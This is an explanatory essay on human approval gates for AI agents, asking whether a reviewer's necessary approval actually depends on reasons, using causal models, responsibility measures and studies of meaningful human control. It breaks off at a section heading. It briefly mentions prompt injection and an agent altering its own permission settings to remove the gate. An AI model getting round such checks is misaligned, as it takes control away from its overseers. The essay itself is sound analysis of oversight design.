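# Human approvals that an AI agent needs but that depend on nothing

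## What is an approval gate, and how can an approval be necessary yet depend on nothing?

An approval gate is a step at which software holds an AI agent's proposed action until a reviewer, usually a person, approves it. Developers use these gates to keep people in charge of programs that can delete files, send messages and spend money. A reviewer who approves everything is as necessary to each action as one who considers each action carefully, because the agent can't proceed without approval in either case. But the first reviewer's approvals don't depend on what the actions are, so she would approve a disastrous one too.

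### Agents and requests

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and uses the results to choose further actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes agents that run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), change program code, call on outside services and browse the web for their users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents. An agent can cause harm if the model misreads the task, makes up a fact or follows an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or email, which is known as prompt injection. Many developers therefore require a person to approve some of the agent's actions before it takes them. Wang and colleagues found approval at runtime in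 15 of the 21 production systems they examined as of April 2026.

A request is one proposed action put to the reviewer for approval. It might be a shell command that deletes a directory, an email with its recipient and text, or a payment of 4,200 euros to a supplier. Many actions never become requests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reading a file needs no approval, but running a shell command or editing a file does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers. The agent runs searches and calculations freely. It also takes recoverable steps, such as modifying a file, without waiting, but the user is notified and can undo them. It must wait for approval before deleting data or sending money. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents may edit the user's project files without asking but must ask before writing anywhere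 else in the home directory, because a write there could change the agent's own permission settings and so remove the gate.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's toolkit, describes how an approval gate works. The developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels a customer's order, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the toolkit checks the mark and looks for a decision already on record. If it finds none, it records a pending approval, pauses the agent without running the call, and passes the pending item to the application, which shows it to the reviewer. In the guide's example, the reviewer sees one line in a terminal with the agent's name, the tool's name and the details of the call, and types y or n. If the reviewer approves, the call runs and the agent resumes where it stopped. If the reviewer refuses, the tool does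 not run and the model receives a rejection message, after which it may try something else. The reviewer can also approve the same tool for the rest of the run. This is a standing permission, an approval given once for a whole class of later actions, and the software no longer pauses for review when the model calls that tool.

### From approval to action, and from reasons to approval

The reviewer at an approval gate controls what the agent does only if two conditions hold. First, the action must depend on the approval, so that it happens if the reviewer approves and doesn't happen otherwise. Second, the reviewer's answer must depend on the reasons for and against the action.

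Engineers have to build the link between an approval and the action it authorises, and they can lose that link without noticing. Before agents, a programmer who approved a merge (the step that adds a change to a shared body of code) typically also held the credential that authorised it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that an agent's process may now hold that credential while the person reads the change somewhere else, so the merge can go ahead without the person's approval. It proposes giving the credential only to a component that checks for a matching record of approval before it acts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of approval steps that only log a click before an action that the click could not have changed. It recommends an audit that the author's own approval queue failed. The audit traces a proposed action through to its lasting effect, to check whether a rejection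 blocks every path and whether a changed action needs a new approval.

Even if the engineering is sound and the reviewer makes no mistake, her approval may not depend on the reasons to refuse, because the prompt may not show them. In the case of the 4,200-euro payment, if the agent took the supplier's account number from a forged email, that is sufficient reason to refuse, but it can affect the reviewer's decision only if she can find it out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) sets out what a reviewer needs to know in general: what the user has allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. Conventional prompts cover the second item in part and omit the other two. For the payment, a prompt with the tool's name and the details of the call would show the amount and the account number, but not the email.

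The failure can also come from the reviewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists the approval gate as a standard design and identifies "approval fatigue" as its characteristic problem, in which users who get too many prompts click approve by reflex. Wang and colleagues describe users who become "OK-button machines".

An approval has counterfactual sensitivity if the reviewer would have refused given sufficient reason to refuse, and would have approved otherwise. Philosophers call the underlying capacity to recognise reasons and act on them "reasons-responsiveness". An insensitive approval does not depend on the reasons for and against the action. The extreme case is a constant approver, who would approve any request.

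### The gate as a small causal model

The two links look alike in ordinary language, since both are cases of one thing depending on another. Structural equations keep them apart. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use such equations to define what it is for one event to cause another. Each equation fixes the value of one variable from the values of others, and it runs in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Three variables describe the gate:

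- R = 1 if the agent requests the action, and 0 if it does not;
- Y = 1 if the reviewer's answer is yes, and 0 if it is no;
- A = 1 if the action happens, and 0 if it does not.

The equation for the action is

A = R and Y,

which makes A equal to 1 only when R and Y are both 1. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, give an equation of the same form for a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match.

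To link reasons to approval, we add a variable S, which is 1 if there is sufficient reason to refuse the request and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who always judged correctly would follow the equation Y = 1 − S, while the constant approver follows Y = 1. In Halpern and Hitchcock's diagrams, an arrow leads from one variable to another only if the value of the first can make a difference in the equation for the second. Both reviewers' diagrams have an arrow from Y to A, but only the perfect judge's has an arrow from S to Y.

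A necessary approval can "depend on nothing" in the sense that nothing about the action affects it. If a person approves every action, their approvals still have causes, perhaps habit, hurry or a manager's instruction, but a modeller can treat these as factors outside the model.

An intervention shows what depends on what by setting a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it. The notation do(Y = 0) means that the equation for Y is replaced with Y = 0 and every other equation stays the same. Interventions give a simple way to apply the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. Halpern and Hitchcock trace this test back to Hume in 1748 and describe it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law.

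In the payment example, the agent asked and the constant approver said yes, so R = 1, Y = 1 and A = 1. Under do(Y = 0), the equation for the action gives "1 and 0", which is 0, and the money stays in the account. The approval was therefore a but-for cause of the payment. The calculation doesn't use the content of the request, so the result is the same for every later request. The agent's request was also a but-for cause, because do(R = 0) stops the payment too, and the test allows more than one cause. The but-for test is known to fail when a second cause was present or would have produced the same effect in the first one's absence, but a gate with a single reviewer and no way around it has no such backup.

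There can be a fact about what would follow from a rejection even though this reviewer never refuses, because an intervention does not have to come about through her own dispositions. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an intervention as an independent process that overrides the usual causes of a variable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that such a process has no essential connection with human action. For example, a colleague could lean over and type n, or a technical fault could turn her yes into a rejection on its way to the agent. Either would stop the payment without her changing her mind.

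The test cannot tell a constant approver from a perfect judge because they differ only in their equation for Y, and do(Y = 0) removes that equation. The calculation therefore ignores how each would answer a worse request. To see the difference, we have to intervene upstream of Y, on the reasons. Suppose a payment is acceptable, so both would approve it, and we then set S = 1, for instance by making the account number a fraudster's. The perfect judge now says no and the payment stops, while the constant approver still says yes and the payment goes through.

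A sample program in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* goes through the list of pending approvals, prints a line stating that approval is required, and approves each item. The sample is meant to show developers the mechanics, and the company's other guide has a version that asks a human. Still, this code satisfies the gate without involving a person. If the command that approves were removed, the order in the example would not be cancelled.

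### Gate and switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by this kind of causal structure. They define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what a decision process can do without the person, whereas engineers and lawyers use the terms as though they marked the person's distance from the process. A person is in the loop if and only if no way of running the process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this role a switch.

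An approval gate and a veto can look almost identical on a screen. At one level of a well-known scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts anyway. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, though the scale treats it as one more step towards autonomy. Whether a product has a gate or a veto can depend on what happens when nobody answers a request. If the request lapses, the approval is a gate. If the action goes ahead, the person has a veto, and the action never needed her approval. OpenAI advises developers of agents for cybersecurity work to have the system "fail closed" when a review times out, so that the action doesn't go ahead without approval.

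A constant approver at a switch lets everything pass by doing nothing, so under the but-for test she contributes to no action. At a gate, where actions need her approval, the same indifferent person is a but-for cause of every action, but only because of how the system is set up. A vigilant person at a switch has counterfactual sensitivity without but-for necessity. She would veto a defective action, but when she watches an acceptable one and lets it pass, she makes no causal difference to it, as Baum and Laux observe.

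Baum and Laux acknowledge that their definition of a gate does not depend on the quality of the reviewer's attention. If a process requires a sign-off before its output can take effect, the sign-off is a gate, "however routine". Someone who must approve every decision and does so without genuine judgment is therefore fully in the loop, but that does not make her an overseer. In their view, an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They also argue that a perfunctory gate can satisfy the wording of the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, whereas the EU's AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems.

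They go further and claim that oversight is always a role outside the decision chain, so a reviewer who both releases actions and guards against bad ones has two roles. This is more contestable, because a reviewer who refuses the forged payment at the gate seems to do exactly what we would want an overseer to do, and it is unclear what a second role adds to the description. But the verdict on the rubber-stamper needs only the weaker point that a reviewer's causal position does not determine whether they exercise judgment.

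### The button and the light

Writers on autonomous weapons had made the same point a decade earlier. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a person in a room who has to press a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. They write that a human has fired the weapon, but that human control over it is far from meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate. It means control that can justify holding humans responsible for what an automated system does, which requires more than a human being present.

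In the terms used above, the light is the request and the press is the approval. The weapon does not fire unless the person presses, so every press is a cause under the but-for test. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) take as a premise that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not substantive human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) cite the button and the light when they argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. They add that even contributing substantially to an outcome through intentional actions may not be enough.

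Horowitz and Scharre attribute the fault to a lack of information, since the person knows nothing about the target or what pressing the button will do. They contrast this person with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also relies on what sensors and computers display, but uses it, with other knowledge of the situation, to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. The comparison shows that depending on a machine for information is not itself the problem. But a lack of information explains only some faulty approval gates, because the information must also be able to change the approver's answer. The constant approver would still approve if her screen showed the forged email, the supplier's true account number and a warning in red.

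### Four reviewers and a thousand requests

In an invented example for comparing four reviewers, an agent puts 1,000 requests through a gate. Of these, 980 are acceptable and 20 are harmful, meaning there is sufficient reason to refuse them. Each reviewer handles all 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Acceptable requests approved (of 980) | Harmful requests approved (of 20) | What the answer depends on |
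|---|---|---|---|
| Constant approver | 980 | 20 | Nothing about the request |
| Careful reviewer | 970 | 4 | The reasons for and against, with some mistakes |
| Coin-tosser | 490 | 10 | The coin |
| Surface reader | 882 | 18 | Whether the request carries a tidy justification |

The constant approver's figures follow from her description. The careful reviewer's figures are assumed, and the coin-tosser's are the averages expected from a fair coin. The surface reader approves any request with a tidy justification, and the example assumes that nine in ten requests have one, whether they are harmful or acceptable.

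The reviewer's approval is a but-for cause of every approved action in the table, including the 500 or so approved by coin toss. Only the careful reviewer's approvals are sensitive to whether a request is harmful. She approves about 99 per cent of the acceptable requests and 20 per cent of the harmful ones, a large difference even though she approves 4 harmful requests and rejects 10 acceptable ones. The other reviewers' approvals are insensitive because each reviewer approves acceptable and harmful requests at the same rate: 100 per cent for the constant approver, 50 per cent for the coin-tosser and 90 per cent for the surface reader.

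A reviewer who sometimes says no can therefore still be insensitive. The coin-tosser refuses half of all requests, and so stops about 10 harmful actions without judging any of them. The surface reader is harder to spot, because her answers do depend on something in the request and she could give a reason for each. If harmful requests had tidy justifications less often, judging by tidiness would make her answers indirectly reflect some of the reasons for or against an action. But the agent's own model may well write the justification, and a model that believes a forged email can explain the payment as neatly as any other.

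The careful reviewer can have the same record as the constant approver. Suppose she has just started work and has seen 50 requests, all of them acceptable. With 20 harmful requests in 1,000, a random batch of 50 will contain none more than a third of the time. At her usual rate, she has about a 60 per cent chance of approving all 50, just as the constant approver would. Her approvals are still sensitive, because she would probably have refused if one of the 50 had been harmful, but a log of her decisions may not show this. This matters for the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that developers should consider dropping the gate for a type of action that users always approve. An unbroken run of approvals may mean that the actions were harmless, but it may also mean that nobody was judging them, in which case the log gives no reason to think the actions are safe.

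## Do finer accounts of causation tell a deciding reviewer from one who only clicks?

A constant approver's yes causes the payment under the but-for test just as much as a careful reviewer's yes does. Philosophers and computer scientists have been refining the test since the 1970s, mostly to handle cases unrelated to attention or judgment. Several of their accounts distinguish a reviewer who never refuses from one who sometimes does, but most of these can't tell whether the reviewer refuses for good reason or at random.

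### When another approval would have been enough

The but-for test breaks down when an outcome has a spare cause. Suppose that a payment goes through if either of two reviewers, Ana and Ben, approves it. With Y₁ for Ana's answer and Y₂ for Ben's, the equation for the action is

A = R and (Y₁ or Y₂).

Ana and Ben both approve the payment, and either approval is enough. The payment therefore still happens under do(Y₁ = 0), which removes Ana's approval, and under do(Y₂ = 0), which removes Ben's. So neither approval passes the test, although nobody else approved the payment. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

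In preemption, one cause keeps another from operating. Ben might see a request only when Ana has refused it, and then approve it himself. Ana's yes fails the test again, because without it Ben would have approved the payment. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example from Paul and Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

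Halpern and Pearl's repair is to run the but-for test while holding other parts of the situation fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, a variable's having a certain value is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The variable had that value, and the outcome occurred.
- There is a set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the candidate cause, the outcome does not occur.
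- No smaller part of the candidate cause meets these conditions. This keeps a sneeze out of the cause of a fire when someone drops a lit cigarette and sneezes.

In the preemption case, Ben did not approve, so Y₂ was 0. If we hold it at 0 and change Ana's yes to a no, the payment stops, so her approval was a cause. In the overdetermination case, Y₂ was 1, and if we hold it at 1, the payment goes through even if Ana refuses. Only the two approvals together count as the cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of" a cause. Halpern and Pearl's two earlier versions let us give other variables values they did not actually have, within limits. We can then suppose that Ben refused, which makes Ana's approval a cause by itself, and the same reasoning applies to Ben's.

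None of this affects a gate with a single reviewer. Halpern proves that whatever passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, since the set of variables to hold fixed can be empty. The repair only adds causes that the but-for test had wrongly excluded, and the constant approver's approval already passed that test. Later refinements also count her approval as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one, due to Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. The request and the approval together suffice for the payment and the request alone does not, so the approval is a cause. The treatment of spare causes remains in dispute. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl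 tradition violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy. But his argument concerns factors that are not necessary on their own, and the approval at a single gate is necessary on its own.

These definitions could not have distinguished a constant approver from a perfect judge anyway. The two differ only in the equation for Y, which these definitions override, as the but-for test does.

The repair can even give causal status to a reviewer who has no control. Suppose Ana is the careful reviewer from the four-reviewer example, and every request she refuses goes to Ben, who approves everything he receives. Ana approves 974 of the 1,000 requests, and under the repaired definition her approval is a cause of each of those actions. Ben approves the other 26, so all 1,000 actions go ahead, including the 20 harmful ones. Ana's judgment affects only whose name is on each approval.

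### Two signatures

Companies often require two signatures on a large payment. At a gate built this way,

A = R and Y₁ and Y₂.

If Ana and Ben are both constant approvers, each approval is a but-for cause, because the payment would not go through if either of them refused. The company has added a necessary cause, but all 20 harmful requests still go through. If a careful reviewer and a constant approver must both sign, they let through 970 acceptable requests and 4 harmful ones, the same as the careful reviewer alone. Two careful reviewers would let through about 960 acceptable requests and, on average, 0.8 harmful ones if their mistakes were independent, which is an optimistic assumption for two people reading the same prompt.

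Grading causes by how close they came to being decisive does not tell the two reviewers apart either. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes one such measure from research on groups. A person's causal responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her choice decisive. A constant approver alone at a gate is already decisive, so N is 0 and she scores 1, the maximum. When two reviewers approve and either approval would be enough, one would have to refuse before the other became decisive, so each scores 1/2. If the company requires both approvals, each scores 1. Two constant approvers who must both click therefore score twice as high as two careful reviewers who both approved a payment that needed only one approval.

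### Causes that actually vary

Waters (2007), in *Causes That Make a Difference*, starts from the practice of geneticists. A fruit fly's eye colour depends on many genes and other factors, but in a laboratory stock where only one relevant gene varies, differences in that gene explain the differences in colour. Waters calls such a gene an actual difference maker in that population. Factors that would change the colour if they varied, but do not vary, are potential difference makers. A factor is an actual difference maker only if it causes the effect, the effect varies in the population, and the factor's own variation accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect.

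For the gate, consider 2,000 moments, with the agent making a request at half of them. If the reviewer always approves, the action happens at the 1,000 moments with a request and at none of the others. The requests account for all the variation in whether the action happens. The reviewer's answer never varies, so it is only a potential difference maker. This fits the intuition that the agent decides what happens and the reviewer only allows it.

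The coin-tosser, however, makes more of an actual difference than anyone else. Her answers and the careful reviewer's each account for all the variation in whether the requested actions happen, but there is more variation with the coin-tosser. Of the 1,000 actions requested, about 500 happen with her, compared with 974 with the careful reviewer. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases with a yes, so it is 0.25 for the coin-tosser and about 0.025, a tenth as much, for the careful reviewer.

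In the earlier example, the answer of a careful reviewer who approves all 50 harmless requests is also only a potential difference maker, not an actual one, like the constant approver's. Waters's concept explains the variation in an actual population, but whether an approval would have been different if the reasons had been different may depend on requests that the agent never made.

### How much a yes can change

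Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, proposed that one event influences another if altering whether, when or how the first happens would alter whether, when or how the second happens. On this account, a cause is linked to its effect by influence, either directly or through a chain of events. In one of his cases, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers. The soldiers obey the major because he is the senior officer, so they would have acted differently if he had shouted something else, but not if the sergeant had.

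The reviewer's click has some influence in this sense. If she clicks an hour later, the money leaves an hour later, and if she clicks "no", it stays. But how she clicks "yes" can't change the amount or the recipient. The agent's request has far more influence, since if the agent had requested 2,400 euros instead of 4,200, 2,400 would have left.

Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010) describes a related property, specificity. In one of his senses, a cause is specific to the extent that many different values of the cause go with many different values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of what we hear, while its on-off switch only determines whether we hear anything. An approval is like the switch, since it has two values and so conveys at most one bit of information about what will happen. A request with an amount and an account number can take millions of values.

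The request is therefore a more specific cause of the action than the approval, no matter who the reviewer is, because a careful reviewer, or even a perfect judge, has the same two possible answers as one who always approves. Lewis and Woodward both compare how much an effect changes with its cause, so applying their ideas to the link from approval to action leaves out the reasons for the approval.

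A developer could give the reviewer more specific influence by letting her edit requests. If she judged that an account number was wrong, she could then correct it instead of only refusing the payment. But a reviewer who altered requests at random would have as much influence as one who corrected them.

### Background conditions

Hart and Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1985), observe that lawyers and ordinary speakers do not treat every necessary condition as a cause. A fire needs oxygen, but an investigator will name a dropped cigarette as the cause, since oxygen is there whether or not anything burns. They distinguish a cause from a mere condition by whether it departs from the normal course of things or is a voluntary human act.

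If a reviewer approves every request, her approval is as regular as the presence of oxygen, which suggests that it is a background condition rather than a cause. It is also a human act, and that counts towards calling it a cause. But Hart and Honoré give special weight to acts that are free, deliberate and informed, and a reviewer who hasn't read the request is not informed. If she reads about the forged email and approves the payment anyway, her act is informed and is much more plausibly a cause, but her approval is no more sensitive to the reasons for or against the payment than it was before.

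Halpern and Hitchcock add normality to the structural equations approach because the equations alone can give the wrong verdict. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison, and the intended victim lives. The same equations describe a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. We call the lightning a cause of the fire, but most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival. Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. A situation in which the candidate cause is changed and the outcome fails to occur counts as evidence of causation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. They also grade causes by the most normal such situation, and the more normal it is, the higher the grade.

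The result depends on what "normal" means, and Halpern and Hitchcock allow both a statistical and a prescriptive reading. If it means "frequent", the constant approver's approval is not a cause of the payment, because a refusal from her would be less normal than an approval. The careful reviewer's approval is not a cause either, because she approves 97 per cent of requests. The coin-tosser's approval is still a cause, because she refuses as often as she approves.

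On a prescriptive reading, "normal" could mean following a company rule that reviewers must refuse payments to forged accounts and approve legitimate ones. Refusing the forged payment is then more normal than approving it, so the constant approver's yes counts as a cause of the payment. That is the right result if the company wants to hold her to its rule. But the approval also counts as a cause if it comes from the coin-tosser or from a careful reviewer who makes a mistake. For a legitimate payment the rule calls for approval, so nobody's approval counts as a cause. The reasons for and against the payment affect these verdicts only through the modeller's decision about which answer was right. The verdicts don't depend on how the reviewer would have answered a different request.

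People's causal judgments shift with norms. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments by Knobe and Fraser in which subjects were more likely to call an action a cause if it violated a policy. Researchers disagree about how much rules matter compared with frequency, and about whether to compare an action with the individual's own habits or with those of a wider group. The constant approver habitually approves forged payments, whereas careful reviewers usually refuse them, so her approval is normal by her own habits but abnormal by theirs.

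Halpern and Hitchcock accept this relativity. They hold that judgments of actual causation serve to assign responsibility after the event, and that the objective part of a causal model is its equations. The constant approver and the careful reviewer differ in the equation for Y.

### The reviewer's share, measured in bits

Douer and Meyer's own measure, ResQu, is meant to help designers work out how much a person will contribute to a system's decisions on average. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an action A that either happens or does not,

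H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the two possibilities. The result is 1 bit for something as uncertain as a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. The conditional entropy H(A | M) is the uncertainty left about A once we know M. If M stands for everything the automated part of the system has measured, inferred and selected, Douer and Meyer define the human's causal responsibility as

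Resp(A) = H(A | M) / H(A) = [H(A, M) − H(M)] / H(A),

where H(A, M) is the joint entropy of the action and the automation's variables. The score is 0 if the automation's variables settle what happens, and 1 if what happens is independent of them.

If the agent makes a request at every moment and the reviewer always approves, nothing varies and the ratio is 0/0. So we return to the population of 2,000 moments, with a request at half of them, and let M be R, whether the agent makes a request. If the reviewer always approves, the action happens exactly when the agent requests it. H(A) is then 1 bit, but no uncertainty about A remains once we know R, so the score is 0.

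With the coin-tosser, the action happens at a quarter of the moments, so H(A) is 0.811 bits. The uncertainty about the action is 0 bits at moments without a request and 1 bit at moments with one, which averages to 0.5 bits. Her score is 0.5/0.811, or 0.62. The table gives scores for all four reviewers, and for two others who refuse at random, in the case where nothing in M reveals which requests are harmful.

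| Reviewer | Requests refused | H(A given R) | H(A) | ResQu score | Harmful requests stopped (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant approver | 0% | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful reviewer | 2.6% | 0.087 | 1.000 | 0.09 | 16 |
| Random refuser, same rate | 2.6% | 0.087 | 1.000 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Surface reader | 10% | 0.234 | 0.993 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.62 | 10 |
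| Random refuser, nine in ten | 90% | 0.234 | 0.286 | 0.82 | 18 |

Random refusals raise the score, and the more of them, the higher it gets. A reviewer who refuses 26 requests at random scores exactly as high as one who refuses 26 after careful thought, although the random refusals stop an average of 0.5 harmful actions instead of 16. If the agent made a request at every moment, a single random refusal in 1,000 would be enough for the maximum score of 1, because R would then explain nothing. This happens because Douer and Meyer assume that there is no noise inside the system, so any uncertainty the automation leaves counts as the human's contribution, even if the human decides at random.

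The surface reader scores 0.24 only because M leaves out the justification for each request. If the agent writes the justifications, they belong among the automation's variables. Her answer depends only on whether the justification is tidy, so her score then falls to 0. ResQu thus identifies a reviewer whose refusals merely pass on something the machine produced, which Waters's account on its own does not.

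In their worked example, a weapon system that classifies targets, Douer and Meyer also assume a rational operator who uses her own information to get the best expected result. This assumption rules out operators who toss a coin, so her share does come from judgment. It shrinks as the machine improves, and falls below 20 per cent when the machine's detection sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from other objects) is more than double hers. Her share is the same whether the weapon waits for her authorisation or fires unless she aborts. A measure meant to express meaningful involvement therefore doesn't distinguish a gate from a veto, which Baum and Laux regard as different in kind.

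### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle, along with a red or green light from a classification system, and had to accept or reject the rectangle. They knew that defective items tended to be longer but that the lengths overlapped. They gained one point for each correct answer, lost one point for rejecting a good item and lost two points for accepting a defective one. They did 100 trials with each of two systems, the first 50 mainly for practice.

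In the first experiment, 60 students worked with a system that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and a less accurate one that classified 69 per cent correctly. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped heavily, so they could not judge well by eye. The second experiment gave 30 students the difficult version of the task and two systems with equally good detection. One system weighted errors in the same way as the students' points, while the other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it showed red on 80 per cent of trials.

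Douer and Meyer computed the ResQu score of an ideally rational inspector and compared it with the score from the students' actual choices. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Student's own ability | System | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
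| 1 | High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Low | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Low | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the average measured score correlated at 0.98 with the prediction and at 0.94 with the students' own ratings. The students felt less responsible when they contributed less, but their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual contribution. Both correlations are between six averages, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which a person who approves an agent's actions may never find out.

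The model's largest errors came when students with low ability used an accurate system that shared their priorities. They should have relied almost entirely on the lights, but they also used their own judgement of the rectangles and did worse than if they had just copied the lights. In the first experiment, these students and the system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. Their score of 46 per cent was nearly four times the ideal, and Douer and Meyer identify overconfidence as the main cause of the gap. So in a real task, too, people can raise their share of the outcome by judging badly.

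### The dairy operator

Someone who judges well can likewise get a low score. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the operator presses a button that floods it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. Pressing the button then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead leave the control room for a quarter of an hour and climb a ladder to look inside, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

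The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty nine times out of ten. That isn't accurate enough to justify a check, because only about 1 alert in 4,000 is false. Even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Pressing the button then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while checking costs about 748. He does best to press the button at every alert, so the sensor's output fully determines what he does and his ResQu score is 0.

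Douer and colleagues told five factory employees about a case in which an operator had followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among them thought his colleague had little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all held him fully or almost fully responsible. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five responses are only anecdotal evidence. They also report that the earlier laboratory study found the same tendency to hold others more responsible than oneself, but the students in that study, by Douer and Meyer, rated another person's responsibility much like their own.

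An operator who has worked out that he should always press the button behaves like one who presses it without thinking, and both score 0. They would behave differently if the sensors got worse. Counting only direct costs, an operator who believes a container still holds milk should climb the ladder to check if more than about 1 in 60 alerts is false. Above that rate, the operator who had done the calculation would start checking, while the other would keep pressing the button.

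## What does it take for an approval to depend on reasons?

A careful reviewer and a constant approver may both approve a harmless payment. Like the two dairy operators, they then differ only in what they would do in other circumstances. Philosophers have analysed such differences to explain what knowledge is and when people are morally responsible for their actions. Both lines of work apply to a reviewer at an approval gate.

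### Two conditionals

Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge deals with beliefs that are right by luck. On this account, someone knows a thing only if they would have believed it if it were true and would not have believed it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a television viewer who sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer later wins the real match too. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that Federer is the champion, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

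If we replace the belief with an approval, and the truth of the belief with the absence of sufficient reason to refuse, we get the two parts of counterfactual sensitivity. The refusal conditional is that the reviewer would have refused if there had been sufficient reason to refuse. The approval conditional is that she would have approved if there had been no such reason.

The constant approver meets the approval conditional and fails the refusal conditional, both because she would approve anything. Her approval of a legitimate payment is right in the same way as the viewer's belief about Federer. A reviewer who refuses everything meets the refusal conditional and fails the approval conditional. The coin-tosser fails both, because she might approve or refuse in either case.

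The word "would" matters in Nozick's conditionals because they concern what would have happened in a situation that did not occur. In elementary logic, "if there is sufficient reason to refuse, she refuses" is true whenever there is no such reason, so it would be true of the constant approver each time she handled a harmless request.

There are many such situations. The account number could have been a fraudster's, the company could already have paid the invoice, or the amount could have had an extra zero. A reviewer might catch the extra zero and miss the other problems, so the refusal conditional has to hold across a good variety of cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The surface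 reader similarly relies on how tidy a justification is.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their tracking condition for whole automated systems on these conditionals, and they accept that a system need not respond correctly every time. Someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose. The careful reviewer can therefore count as sensitive despite her mistakes, but her four approvals of harmful requests fail the refusal conditional, because there was a reason to refuse each request and she approved it.

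### Recognising a reason and acting on it

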